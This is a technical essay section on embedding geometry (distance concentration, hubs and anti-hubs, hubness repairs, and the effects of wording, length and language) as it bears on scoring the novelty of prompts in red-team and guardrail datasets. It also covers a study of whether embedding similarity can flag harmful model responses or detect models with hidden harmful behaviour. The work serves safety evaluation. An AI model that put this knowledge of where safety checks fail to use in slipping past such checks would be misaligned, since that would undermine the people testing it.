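Treat x as the difference between two embeddings, so that its length is their distance. As dimensions are added, the relative variance of the squared distance approaches

Var(y²) / (E(y²) + N/S)²

where N is the total noise variance and S is the sum of the aᵢ². Let y be standard normal, so that E(y²) = 1 and Var(y²) = 2. If every coordinate has a = 1 and a noise variance of 1, the result is 2/(1 + 1)² = 0.5, however long the vectors are. If only one coordinate in ten carries the factor, it is 2/(1 + 10)² = 0.017. With 384 independent coordinates and no shared factor it would be 2/384, or 0.005. Adding coordinates is therefore harmless if enough of them carry shared information, but coordinates of pure noise bring concentration back.

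Distances may not concentrate even with an unlimited number of hidden factors. Durrant and Kabán give examples in which the coordinates share enough of those factors to prevent concentration.

They also compared real datasets. In a set of gene measurements with 9,857 dimensions, at least half of the other samples were no more than 1.29 times as far from any given sample as its nearest neighbour was (1.67 times in squared distance). Distances varied much more in four text collections, which had between 4,563 and 13,649 dimensions, one per dictionary word. The number of dimensions alone therefore doesn't determine whether "nearest" is meaningful, although vectors with one dimension per word are not modern embeddings.

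For modern encoders, most of the evidence concerns intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the data vary. A crumpled sheet of paper occupies three dimensions but has an intrinsic dimension of 2. Tsukagoshi and Sasano embedded their 10,000 Wikipedia texts as vectors of up to 4,096 numbers and estimated intrinsic dimensions from about 11 to 81. With instructions for judging similarity, the estimates were between 33 and 42. At those values, the Gaussian formula gives a spread of 11–12% of the mean distance, compared with 1–3% when it uses the full number of embedding dimensions.

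That is a large improvement, but it still leaves close neighbours hard to tell apart. Tsukagoshi and Sasano used an estimator called TwoNN, which compares each text's distances to its two nearest neighbours, r₁ and r₂. For points spread evenly over a surface of intrinsic dimension D,

P( r₂/r₁ > t ) = t^(−D)

With D = 40, the second-nearest neighbour is less than 1.8% farther away than the nearest for half of the texts, so a slight rewording could easily swap the two.

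Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that TwoNN and similar estimators fall far below the true dimension when it is high. The estimates also rise through the early layers of many networks, although they prove that the true dimension cannot increase from one layer to the next. These errors matter less for novelty scores because TwoNN works directly from nearest-neighbour distances. Even if the true dimension is not 40, a low estimate still indicates that first neighbours stand out more than they would if the coordinates were independent.

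Older word embeddings provide some evidence that this structure comes from language. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (2026) compared GloVe and Word2Vec vectors with random Gaussian vectors that had the same covariance, and found that the word vectors had a lower local dimension. Training on shuffled text removed most of this difference, so the difference depends largely on which words occur together.

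Shortening the vectors may not reduce whatever concentration remains. Tsukagoshi and Sasano found that keeping only the first quarter of each embedding barely hurt performance, which suggests that the discarded numbers were largely redundant, and removing redundant numbers changes the distances little. Cutting further can do harm. In *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch*, Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and Luo (2026) construct worst-case sets of comparisons of the form "i is closer to j than to k" that an embedding with enough dimensions satisfies completely. They prove that below a certain fraction of that number of dimensions, no embedding does much better than the 50% expected from chance.

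### Stability in real retrieval systems

In *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*, Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues (2026) asked why vector search works well in practice if distances are supposed to converge. They call a search stable if the ratio of farthest to nearest distance does not converge to 1. They measured this ratio for two kinds of embedding on five standard retrieval datasets.

Real embeddings don't behave like the simulated ones. ColBERT is an encoder that keeps a separate vector for every token. Even for the query with the least contrast, the farthest token vector was 1.91 to 2.59 times as far away as the nearest, depending on the dataset. SPLADE produces vectors of 30,522 numbers, most of them zero, and its ratio averaged between 2.4 and 4.7. With that many independent Gaussian coordinates, the ratio would be below 1.05 even among a million points.

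Neither encoder produces the single dense vector that most builders of safety datasets use, so the evidence for those vectors is indirect. The ratio also depends only on the nearest and farthest distances. One near-duplicate can make it large even if all the other points are equally far away, so a high ratio doesn't guarantee that the points in between are ranked reliably.

Lakshman and colleagues also studied what happens when each text is a set of vectors. There are two common ways to compare a query set A with a document set B:

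average pooling = mean of r(a, b) over all pairs
Chamfer distance = sum over a in A of the smallest r(a, b)

They prove that Chamfer distance keeps the search stable if the search among individual vectors is stable by a clear margin and two technical conditions hold. A form of Chamfer distance also serves as a diversity score. Averaging the distances instead can destroy stability. In their counterexample, every document that contains a vector v also contains its opposite, −v. For any query vector a, cos(a, v) and cos(a, −v) add to zero, so the average cosine distance is 1 for every document. Chamfer distance avoids this cancellation because it uses only the closer of the two vectors.

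The same cancellation can occur in encoders that average their token vectors. If those vectors have length 1, the average cosine distance between two texts' tokens equals 1 − ā·b̄, where ā and b̄ are the averaged vectors. But contrastive training pushes the averaged vectors of different texts apart, so severe cancellation is unlikely in a well-trained encoder. Chamfer distance was also far more stable than averaging on real ColBERT embeddings, though that comparison favours Chamfer distance because ColBERT is designed to use it.

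Lakshman and colleagues warn that low intrinsic dimension does not guarantee an accurate neighbour search. They searched a million simulated vectors for each query's ten nearest neighbours, using two popular approximate methods, which save time by checking only some of the vectors. With independent Gaussian coordinates, both methods already missed true neighbours at 32 dimensions, which is within the range of intrinsic dimensions estimated for real embeddings. When the vectors formed five clusters, the methods kept working in higher dimensions.

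This warning concerns the search method more than the distances. A builder with a few thousand prompts can avoid the problem by comparing every pair exactly. The problem matters for anyone who uses an approximate index to check candidates against millions of prompts. If the index misses a candidate's true nearest neighbour, the error can only make the candidate look more novel than it is.

### Near-duplicates and outliers

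Beyer and colleagues note that nearest-neighbour search remains meaningful in high dimensions if the data form tight clusters and the query falls inside one of them. A builder can then trust that this cluster is closer than the others, though the order of the points within it may mean little. If the query falls outside every cluster, choosing the nearest cluster has the same weakness as choosing the nearest point in unclustered data.

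The distance score is better at rejecting copies than at choosing the most original of several prompts that are all unlike the set. A light paraphrase of an existing prompt should fall inside that prompt's cluster, where distance works well, but a novelty search looks for candidates outside every cluster, where distances are most alike. Collecting more prompts helps only a little. According to *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012), nearest neighbours stand out more as a database grows, but only very slowly in high dimensions.

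In the worked example, with 384 independent dimensions, a near-duplicate with a cosine of 0.95 is nearly 19 standard deviations above the average unrelated pair. If the earlier rewording shifts one of the two embeddings, their cosine falls to about 0.90, still far above the 0.16 of the closest unrelated prompt. But the same rewording could easily reverse the order of two unrelated candidates whose highest cosines are 0.15 and 0.17. The theorem is therefore a good reason to doubt small differences in distance, but not the gap between a near-duplicate and an unrelated prompt.

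Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing the nearest distance with the average distance before relying on the nearest one. To test a novelty ranking, a builder can also reword several candidates a few times each and score every version. If scores vary as much between versions of one candidate as between different candidates, the encoder isn't precise enough to rank the candidates exactly, and broad bands of novelty would be more accurate.

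## Prompts that are everyone's neighbour and prompts that are nobody's

A vague prompt such as "Help me trick someone" may be a hub, meaning that it is among the nearest neighbours of dozens of specific requests. Other prompts in the same set are anti-hubs, which are not among the nearest neighbours of any prompt. Both arise partly from the geometry of high-dimensional data, so a new prompt can look already covered or original for reasons unrelated to its content.

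### Counting how often a prompt is a neighbour

The k-occurrence of a prompt x, written Nₖ(x), is the number of other prompts that have x among their k nearest neighbours. Each of the n prompts in a set has k nearest neighbours, so the k-occurrences add up to nk and their average is always k. Hubs make the distribution of k-occurrences more uneven but don't change this average.

In a made-up example with ten prompts and k = 2, eight prompts are specific requests on unrelated subjects, such as a fake review, a forged parking permit and a rigged raffle. Their embeddings have length 1 and are perpendicular, so any two are 1.41 apart. The other two prompts, "Help me trick someone" and "Write something misleading", lie close together near the origin, about 1 away from each specific request. The two vague prompts are therefore the nearest neighbours of all eight specific ones, which fills 16 of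 the 20 places in the neighbour lists. Each vague prompt's own neighbours are the other vague prompt and one specific prompt, which we assume is different for each. The vague prompts then have k-occurrences of 9 each, two specific prompts have 1, and six have 0, which still averages 2.

Two scores summarise this unevenness. The first is the skewness of the k-occurrences:

skewness = average of ((Nₖ(x) − k) / σ)³

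where σ is their standard deviation. It is 0 when the counts are symmetrical around k, and a few very large counts can raise it a lot because of the cube. The second is the Robin Hood score, which Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, give as

H = Σ |Nₖ(x) − k| / (2k(n − 1))

The Robin Hood score is roughly the share of places that would have to move from prompts with too many to prompts with too few. In the example, the skewness is 1.46 and the Robin Hood score is 0.78. Fourteen of the 20 places would have to move, but the formula divides by 18 instead of 20, a difference that vanishes in large sets. The free software *scikit-hubness* (Feldbauer, Rattei and Flexer, 2019) computes both measures.

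### Why points near the centre become hubs

The standard account is *Hubs in Space*, a 2010 paper by Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović. According to Nielsen and Hansen, the paper found that a point's k-occurrence correlates strongly with its closeness to the data mean. When the data form several clusters, the hubs tend to be near the cluster means instead.

Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, explain the effect for points with independent Gaussian coordinates and a mean of zero. The squared distance between x and y is

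‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y

When we rank the neighbours y of a given x, the term ‖x‖² is the same for all of them and drops out. The term 2x·y depends on the pair, but ‖y‖², the squared distance of y from the centre, is the same for every x. A small ‖y‖² therefore moves y up every other point's list.

Salvy and colleagues then drop 2x·y, because high-dimensional random vectors are nearly perpendicular. That simplifies too much, since this term accounts for about two-thirds of the variance in the ranking. The remaining third, which comes from ‖y‖², is enough to produce large hubs. With 10,000 points and k = 10, under a normal approximation for very high dimensions, a point at a typical distance from the centre gets about 0.8 places in other points' nearest-neighbour lists. A point whose ‖y‖² is one standard deviation below average gets about 10 places, and one two standard deviations below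 gets about 90. In 768 dimensions, one standard deviation is only 5% of the average ‖y‖².

The advantage of being near the centre hardly matters in three dimensions, because the ten nearest neighbours of x are so close to x that they are all about as far from the centre as x is. In hundreds of dimensions, distance concentration leaves even the nearest neighbours far away, so being slightly more central decides many rankings. Deleting the hubs doesn't help, because the next most central points become hubs instead.

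High dimension alone does not produce hubs. Salvy and colleagues, following a 2013 argument by Low and others, say the underlying cause is uneven density, since a point's neighbours tend to lie in the direction where the data are denser. Points spread evenly over a sphere have no denser region, and they produce no hubs in any number of dimensions. Nielsen and Hansen ran simulations that fit this explanation. They drew 10,000 Gaussian points, measured hubness with k = 10, then rescaled every point to length 1 and measured again.

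| Dimensions | Skewness | Robin Hood | Skewness at unit length | Robin Hood at unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.10 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 2.32 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 768 | 11.62 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.12 |

Most embeddings already have length 1, but this prevents hubs only if their directions are evenly spread. When Nielsen and Hansen gave the Gaussian data a nonzero mean, rescaling to length 1 left the hubs in place unless they subtracted the mean first. Embeddings that crowd into a few directions have a nonzero mean, and real texts also form clusters.

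### Hubs in real embeddings

Nielsen and Hansen tested four ready-made encoders from the Sentence-BERT family on three collections of text. They suggest treating skewness above 3 as high. It ranged from 6.6 to 11.5 on 20 Newsgroups, a set of online discussion posts, but only from 1.8 to 2.1 on AG News and Yahoo Answers.

The Robin Hood score ranks the collections in the opposite order, at 0.35 to 0.39 on 20 Newsgroups and 0.58 to 0.69 on the other two. Nielsen and Hansen caution that the score's baseline differs between datasets, but blank posts may also explain part of the disagreement. Of the 268 blank posts in 20 Newsgroups, 252 had a k-occurrence of 0 and ten had one above 100. Identical texts have identical embeddings, so each blank post has 267 neighbours at distance zero, and the software has to choose ten. Choosing the same ten every time would produce almost exactly this pattern.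 Ten counts of about 260 could add several points to the skewness of a collection this size, so some of the apparent hubness probably comes from duplicates. Anyone who measures hubness in a prompt set should remove exact duplicates first.

Three somewhat newer encoders, OpenAI's ada-002, GTE-large and BGE-large, showed milder hubness on a much smaller set. *Are we describing the same sound?* (Peter, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) embedded 150 terms that listeners had used to describe piano performances. With k = 8, the skewness was 1.12 for ada-002, 1.13 for GTE and 1.97 for BGE, compared with 0.37 for a random baseline. A list of short terms is very different from a prompt collection, although both cover a narrow domain.

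The raw states of language models can have far more hubs, and the number varies widely between models. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) compared 50,000 short text fragments by the final state of each model. A fragment counted as a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others. On one corpus, Pythia had 404 hubs and OLMo had 41. Rescaling the states to unit length reduced Pythia's count to 156 and left OLMo's at 41. The hubs tended to be neighbours of fragments with unrelated meanings.

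Salvy and colleagues found hubs in all 17 combinations of dataset and encoder that they tested, 16 with images and one with music. They counted how often each point appeared among other points' five nearest neighbours (k = 5), then compared the most frequent 1% of points with the average. Without hubs, that 1% would appear slightly more than twice as often as average, and fewer than 1% of points would be anti-hubs. In the least affected image case, the top 1% appeared 4.4 times as often as average and 10% of points were anti-hubs. In the worst case, the figures were 16.6 times and 31%. Newer encoders can have more hubness than older ones. The image encoder DINOv3, which has 4,096 dimensions, had more than its 1,024-dimensional predecessor on all four image datasets.

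Pooling also seems to make a large difference. *HypRAG* (Madhu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) searched 100,000 web passages with 6,980 queries and kept the top ten results for each. Two of its encoders work in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry with more room far from the centre.

| Encoder and pooling | Skewness | Passages never retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, one special token's vector | 141.4 | 97.5% |
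| Ordinary, average of token vectors | 71.3 | 74.3% |
| Hyperbolic, average favouring tokens far from the centre | 17.0 | 61.6% |

In the last column, at least 30% of the passages must go unretrieved because the queries produce only 69,800 results, and random results would miss about 50%. The outward-weighted average is therefore not far from an even spread, whereas with the special-token version all 69,800 results came from about 2,550 passages. The two hyperbolic rows are a fair comparison of pooling methods, but the middle row also uses a different geometry.

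None of these studies measured safety prompts, and the general-purpose text encoders for which they report k-occurrences are from 2023 or earlier. Anyone building a red-team set would need to count its hubs to know how many it has.

### How a generic prompt could hide new ones

Without measurements on safety sets, we have to infer the effect there from geometry. A prompt at the centre of a set is closer to all the others than they are to one another. If the embeddings have length 1 and the average cosine between pairs is b, the mean embedding has length √b. The average cosine between a prompt and the direction of that mean is also √b, so even a perfectly generic prompt could have an average cosine of at most √b with the others.

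Parupudi's average cosine between random pairs is 0.308 for BGE-large, so a perfectly central text would have an average cosine of 0.55 with the others. If a safety set with the same average contained such a prompt, a typical candidate's novelty score would be at most about 0.45 in cosine distance, even if nothing in the set covered the candidate's subject. On all-MiniLM-L6, where random pairs average 0.018, the central text would average only 0.13. Generic prompts are therefore a bigger problem on encoders that give random pairs a high average cosine.

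The effect on a duplicate filter depends on its threshold. A central prompt would have an average cosine of 0.95 with the rest only if b, the average cosine between pairs of prompts, were about 0.90, which is unlikely with a well-spread encoder. It would reach an average of 0.85 with a b of only 0.72. E5-large averages 0.70 on ordinary sentences, and safety prompts could well exceed that. With such an encoder, a filter set at 0.85 might reject a large share of new requests as duplicates of one vague prompt.

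The clearest evidence that hubs inflate coverage comes from images. Salvy and colleagues studied scores that treat a real image as covered if a generated image falls within its neighbourhood. They applied one such score to an image generator with and without guidance. Guidance makes each image more typical of its category, so it should reduce variety, but it raised the score from 0.64 to 0.83. After they corrected for hubs, guidance lowered the score from 0.79 to 0.55, as expected. In a separate set of bedroom pictures, one generated image fell within the neighbourhoods of 64 real images before the correction and four afterwards. Those four were more like the generated image than the original 64 were on average.

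A text example suggests the same thing, but is less reliable. Madhu and colleagues asked questions about a television manual and found that a GTE encoder retrieved the same generic passages, on subjects such as picture quality, for every query. A failure this complete could also come from how they ran the encoder, and they don't report k-occurrences for it.

A common type of prompt can have a similar effect without any single hub. In *The Crowded Embedding Space*, Ashrafi and Roth (2026) embedded 50 plot summaries of film noir with all-MiniLM-L6-v2. At first, almost every summary's nearest neighbour was another film noir. After they added about 2,000 action, thriller and crime plots, fewer than 20% of the film noir summaries still had another film noir as their nearest neighbour. Prompts with a rare framing in a safety set might similarly have nearest neighbours with a common framing, although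 Ashrafi and Roth tested neither prompts nor k-occurrence.

### Are anti-hubs novel?

An anti-hub can have a low novelty score. The k-occurrence of x is the number of other prompts that have x among their k nearest neighbours, while its novelty score depends only on the distance to its own nearest neighbour. For example, at least 252 of the blank posts were anti-hubs, yet each had an identical copy and would get a novelty score of zero.

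The two do tend to go together for points far from the centre. In the Gaussian case,

novelty(x)² = ‖x‖² + min (‖y‖² − 2x·y), over all y in the set

The novelty score includes the term ‖x‖², which dropped out when we ranked neighbours. This term raises the score of any candidate far from the centre, and such a candidate is also unlikely to be a near neighbour of any other prompt. A garbled string, a very long prompt or a prompt in a language the encoder handles badly could therefore look highly novel if its embedding lies far from the rest. A method that repeatedly selects the farthest prompt would pick such a prompt early.

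Such prompts may not lie far out, and the evidence on garbled text is mixed. Some of the largest hubs that Nielsen and colleagues found in Mistral's states were garbled sentences, including one with the words "He loads prepare a heavy energy for page". One of Llama's hubs was a list of hexadecimal numbers. This may be because the corpus contained many such fragments, which formed a cluster with its own central members. If so, the first garbled prompt in a safety set might be an outlier, while later ones look redundant next to it.

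### Some hubs are meaningful

Hubs can also reflect a real property of the data. A language model chooses the next token by comparing the text so far with every token in its vocabulary. Nielsen and colleagues treated the ten most probable tokens as the text's nearest neighbours. In all five models they studied, at least one token was a neighbour of more than 10,000 of the 50,000 text fragments. The main hubs were line breaks, commas and words such as "the" and "and". Their k-occurrence had a rank correlation of at least 0.63 with how often they appeared in the corpus the fragments came from.

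On one corpus, Pythia's top prediction was correct 39% of the time when it was one of these hubs and 28% of the time when it wasn't. Nielsen and colleagues also proved that the comparison behind these predictions isn't subject to distance concentration unless the model gives all tokens nearly equal probability, so the hubs must have another cause.

A hub in a safety set could be just as legitimate. If many prompts are light rewordings of one request, the plainest version should be a near neighbour of them all. Before changing any distances, a builder should read the largest hubs alongside a sample of their neighbours, which is a quick way to tell a common request from an artefact of the embedding geometry.

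### Repairs

Centring embeddings and then rescaling them to unit length can reduce hubness. Nielsen and Hansen use a stronger version called f-norm, which replaces the values in each dimension with draws from a standard normal distribution, keeping their rank order, and then rescales every embedding to unit length.

Other methods keep the embeddings and change the distances. Mutual proximity replaces the distance d between x and y with the probability that each is the other's nearest neighbour. If we treat the two directions as independent, a common way to estimate it is

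MP(x, y) = (share of points farther than d from x) × (share of points farther than d from y)

Suppose a hub h is 1.00 from x and an ordinary prompt y is 1.05 from x. Among the other prompts, 99% are farther from x than h is, but only 50% are farther from h than x is, because h is about 1.00 from everything. Multiplying these two shares gives h and x a mutual proximity of about 0.50. If y and x are each closer to the other than 98% of prompts are, their mutual proximity is 0.96, so y is the nearest neighbour of x by this measure.

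Local scaling compares each distance with what is normal around the two points:

LS(x, y) = 1 − exp(−d² / (σₓ σᵧ))

where σₓ is the distance from x to, say, its fifth-nearest neighbour. Let this distance be 0.95 for h and 1.10 for y. Because σₓ is the same in both comparisons, only d² divided by the other σ matters. That gives 1.05 for h and 1.00 for y, so y again moves ahead.

Nielsen and Hansen classified each text by the labels of its nearest neighbours to check whether such repairs improve neighbourhoods. The results for all-MiniLM-L12-v2 on 20 Newsgroups were typical of the four encoders.

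| Repair | Skewness | Robin Hood | Classification errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.45 | 0.35 | 32.4% |
| f-norm | 2.22 | 0.33 | 32.4% |
| Mutual proximity | 16.24 | 0.28 | 30.2% |
| Both | 1.88 | 0.29 | 30.0% |

Together, the two repairs removed 7–9% of the errors across the four encoders. f-norm alone removed most of the skewness but left the error rate unchanged, while mutual proximity alone increased the skewness and reduced the errors, so lower skewness does not explain the improvement. Blank posts probably account for this mismatch too. Mutual proximity left ten of them with k-occurrences above 100, but f-norm separates identical texts because it has to give tied values different ranks. With both repairs, every blank post had a k-occurrence between 4 and 17.

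On AG News and Yahoo Answers, the same combination changed the four encoders' error rates by at most 0.3 percentage points. Nielsen and Hansen suggest that there was too little hubness to fix, and that in such cases altering the embeddings may do more harm than good. They also trained 540 encoders, and the combination reduced errors in every case where the skewness was above 3 before it was applied.

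Salvy and colleagues compared seven repairs on image and music embeddings. Rescaling to unit length lowered the average share of anti-hubs from 20% to 12%. Mutual proximity brought it to 8% and local scaling to 5%. The best method, ICDM, reduced it to almost zero by repeatedly applying

new distance = d · μ̄ / √(μₓ μᵧ)

where μₓ is the average distance from x to its K nearest neighbours and μ̄ is the average of this quantity over all points. The process continues until μ is practically the same for every point.

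This is a serious drawback for a novelty score, because μ is the novelty score, averaged. Once ICDM has finished, every prompt in the set is equally novel by that measure. For a new candidate, Salvy and colleagues calculate a scaling factor from the existing data alone, and reject the candidate if its factor is too different from those of its neighbours. That makes sense for judging whether a generated image is realistic, but in red-teaming it could discard the unusual prompts the builder wants. A safer approach is to use a repaired distance to find the existing prompt most like the candidate, then compare the two texts directly or report their original distance.

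## What moves a prompt in embedding space: harm, framing, wording or length

Centring, whitening and similar repairs change how a builder compares embeddings, but they can't recover a difference that the encoder doesn't capture. There is also no single correct similarity for an encoder to learn. In the data that Zhang and colleagues used for *CASE*, the same pair of sentences could get the top rating of 5 when people compared one aspect and the bottom rating of 1 when they compared another. Without training on this task, the best of six encoders reached a rank correlation of only 37.6 out of 100 with the ratings, even though its input stated which aspect to compare. A tester looking for new harms also cares about one aspect of a prompt, and ordinary embeddings mix it with all the others.

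### Topic is easier than purpose

Embeddings can separate types of harm when the requests are undisguised. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) embedded undisguised harmful requests from 14 categories of cyberattack with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, then sorted them into 14 clusters without using the labels. Most categories stayed largely together. In a test set of such requests, a prompt from a new category would therefore probably look novel. But each category has its own vocabulary, so the result doesn't show whether the encoder responds to the harm or to the words that usually come with it.

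Embeddings capture finer distinctions less well. *Topic Is Not Agenda* (2026) used citations to group scientific papers into sub-fields and then into narrower research agendas. Across four embedding models, 44–52% of a paper's ten nearest neighbours came from its own sub-field. The share from its own agenda was 19 to 35 percentage points lower, depending on the discipline. Part of that drop is unavoidable, since a narrower group has fewer members. Still, a new harm on a familiar topic is a similar case, and a red-team builder should expect its embedding to reflect the topic more than the harm.

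Embedding models have even more trouble with unstated intent. *Position* (2025), which argues that embeddings should capture implied meaning, tested leading models on datasets where the reader has to infer what the writer means. The models did only slightly better than a baseline that compares tokens. The purpose of many red-team prompts is deliberately hidden, so this weakness matters more for them than for search queries.

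### Shared words can outweigh a reversed meaning

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) varied wording and meaning independently. Each of 20 original sentences had variants that kept its meaning and variants that reversed or broke it. Half of each kind shared most of the original's words, and half shared few. Frias compared each variant with its original using nine encoder configurations.

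The results are AUC values, which give the chance that a randomly chosen example of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen example of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With meaning held fixed, pairs with similar wording almost always scored higher than pairs with different wording (0.975–1.000). With wording held fixed, the AUC for distinguishing pairs with the same meaning from pairs with different meanings ranged from 0.440 to 0.815, depending on the encoder. The test has only 80 pairs, so the exact values are uncertain, but the gap between the two ranges is large.

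In real prompts, people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it by replacing nearly every word. Frias measured the overlap in wording with the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. It was about 0.72 for natural reversals and 0.06 for full restatements. In all 180 comparisons between the two, the restatement moved the embedding farther than the reversal did, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. When Frias matched the word overlap, the reversal moved it farther in 29 of 36 comparisons. The encoders respond to meaning, but wording has a much larger effect in natural text.

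The earlier café prompts have almost the same overlaps. The request for a fake one-star review of a rival's café (D) has a Jaccard index of 0.70 with the original five-star request (A), while B, which rewords A, has an index of 0.06 with it. A typical encoder would therefore probably place the rewording further from A than it places the new harm.

Negation is an extreme case of a small edit with a large effect on meaning. In *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), most of the general-purpose encoders failed to rate a sentence as clearly more similar to its paraphrase than to its simple negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) measured the shift in the text half of models that match images with captions. Adding "not" moved the embedding vector by 31% of its length. If the vector's length stays the same, the cosine between the two embeddings is 1 − 0.31²/2, or 0.95, which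 is a common cut-off for duplicates. The shifts for different concepts had an average pairwise cosine of 0.62, so negation moves many texts in roughly the same direction.

This is a practical problem for guardrail datasets, which need harmless near-twins of harmful prompts to test whether the guardrail blocks too much. "How do I avoid posting fake reviews?" is a useful companion to a request for fake reviews, but a duplicate filter may delete it. LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, includes such a filter with a default similarity cut-off of 0.95. On Frias's texts, the filter dropped the contradicting document 20–90% of the time. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) tries to fix the encoder by training it further on contrasting sentences that a language model wrote. Choosing a better encoder is not always enough. Frias put the encoder that had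 seemed best into a real system's check for changed instructions, and the check did no better than chance on separately written examples.

### Length and position

In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words, then calculated the mean cosine between different comments at each length.

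| Encoder | First 10 words | First 150 words |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3, averaged without similarity training | 0.904 | 0.968 |
| BGE-base | 0.452 | 0.612 |

For BGE, the mean cosine distance fell by 29%, from 0.548 to 0.388, as the comments got longer. A third encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 at every length. Cutting a comment also removes content, so this does not test length alone, but the authors and subjects were the same throughout. With an encoder like BGE, a set of long role-play prompts would tend to look less diverse than a set of short requests, even if it covered as many harms.

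The effect of length was large enough to produce a false finding. An earlier study by Liu used DeBERTa embeddings and concluded that conservatives' comments on one Reddit forum became more alike after late 2022, relative to their earlier trend, while liberals' comments on another forum changed far less. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, from any group or month, and 81% of the difference between the two groups remained. When they compared only comments of similar length, the difference was no longer statistically significant with any of the three encoders.

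Both steps would work for prompts. A builder who thinks a new generator produces more varied prompts than an old one can replace each prompt with a random one of the same length from the combined pool, then recalculate the scores. If the gap in scores remains, length explains it. This check is still needed after centring. When Liu and Shu centred the DeBERTa embeddings, the mean cosine was 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150, so the scores still depended on length, but in a different way.

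*An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) found no single embedding dimension that correlated strongly with the relative length of 4,410 paraphrases. The correlations averaged zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. If the examples were independent, chance alone would give a standard deviation of only about 0.015. Unless they were far from independent, many dimensions contained a little information about length, and these small effects can add up across hundreds of dimensions.

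The position of words in a text also affects its embedding. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) compared the embeddings of 10,000 passages with those of their beginnings, middles and ends. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the average cosine similarities were 0.870, 0.745 and 0.725. For most of the other models, the beginning was also closest to the full passage. This may partly be because passages tend to introduce their subject early. Red-team prompts often open with a scenario and leave the request until the end, so their embeddings may reflect the scenario more than the harm.

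### Style and language

The evidence on style is weaker. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) started with 96 versions of one story about a bus journey and had three language models rewrite them in the styles of Proust, Céline and Yourcenar. It concludes that embeddings reliably capture an author's style. But its main analysis reduces the embeddings to two dimensions, which can distort distances. It also sorted the embeddings of all 1,248 texts into three clusters and scored how well these matched the three groups of texts (the bus stories, the authors' originals and the rewrites). The thirteen models scored between 0.57 and 0.77. The rewrites make up 69% of the collection, so putting everything in one cluster would score 0.69, and only one model beat that. Style probably does move embeddings, but these scores don't tell us how far. (Some encoders are trained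 specifically to detect style, and Su and colleagues use one to check their diversity results.)

Language can have a much clearer effect. *Steering beyond Language* (2026) compared each sentence with its translation and with an unrelated sentence in the original language. In 36.2% of comparisons, the unrelated sentence was closer. The embeddings came from language models that had not been trained to compare texts, so a good multilingual encoder may well do better. With an encoder that has this weakness, a translation of an old prompt would often look more novel than an unrelated prompt in the original language.

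### How much safety signal is left when the topic is fixed

*A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, October 2026) provides the most careful test of whether plain embeddings reflect harm, though it studies models' responses instead of prompts. It examines a rule that averages the embeddings of known safe responses and scores a new response by its cosine similarity to that average, the "safe prototype". Zanbaghi and colleagues proposed a score of this kind in 2025 to detect models with hidden harmful behaviour.

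The main data come from BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, two public collections in which people labelled responses as safe or unsafe. Kadadekar kept only the BeaverTails prompts that had both safe and unsafe responses, and only the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs with one safe and one unsafe response to the same prompt. This prevents a score from getting a high AUC just because some topics attract more unsafe responses. The table gives the AUC for two encoders from the Sentence-BERT family, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and all-mpnet-base-v2.

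| Score | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the safe prototype | 0.509–0.533 | 0.457–0.491 |
| Response length alone | 0.529 | 0.595 |
| Twelve simple style features | 0.561 | 0.640 |
| Safe average minus unsafe average | 0.588–0.590 | 0.668–0.690 |
| Trained linear classifier | 0.632–0.639 | 0.733–0.775 |

The safe prototype performed close to chance. With MiniLM, it ranked the safe response higher in 48.3% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. Style features such as length, punctuation, capital letters and lists did better than the prototype with both encoders and with the two Qwen language models that Kadadekar tested.

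The geometry explains how "similar to safe" can fail. Let μₛ and μᵤ be the average embeddings of the safe and unsafe responses. The average difference between their prototype scores is

gap = ‖μₛ‖ − (μᵤ·μₛ) / ‖μₛ‖

This quantity can be negative. Suppose μₛ has length 0.40, μᵤ has length 0.44 and their cosine is 0.95. The average safe response scores 0.40 and the average unsafe one scores 0.44 × 0.95, or 0.418, so the unsafe responses look safer. On these datasets, the actual cosine between the averages was 0.947–0.967 with the two sentence encoders. Safe and unsafe responses to the same prompts share a topic, which dominates both averages.

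Subtracting the unsafe average from the safe one cancels most of the common part, and the remaining direction helps distinguish safe from unsafe responses. Its AUC was higher than that of the style features by about 0.03 on BeaverTails and 0.03–0.05 on PKU-SafeRLHF, though this margin may include aspects of style that the twelve features miss. The trained classifier did better still, so the embeddings contain more information about safety than a simple average extracts. But when Kadadekar set the threshold to let through about 5% of unsafe responses, the subtraction method accepted only 8–9% of the safe ones on BeaverTails and 15–17% on PKU-SafeRLHF.

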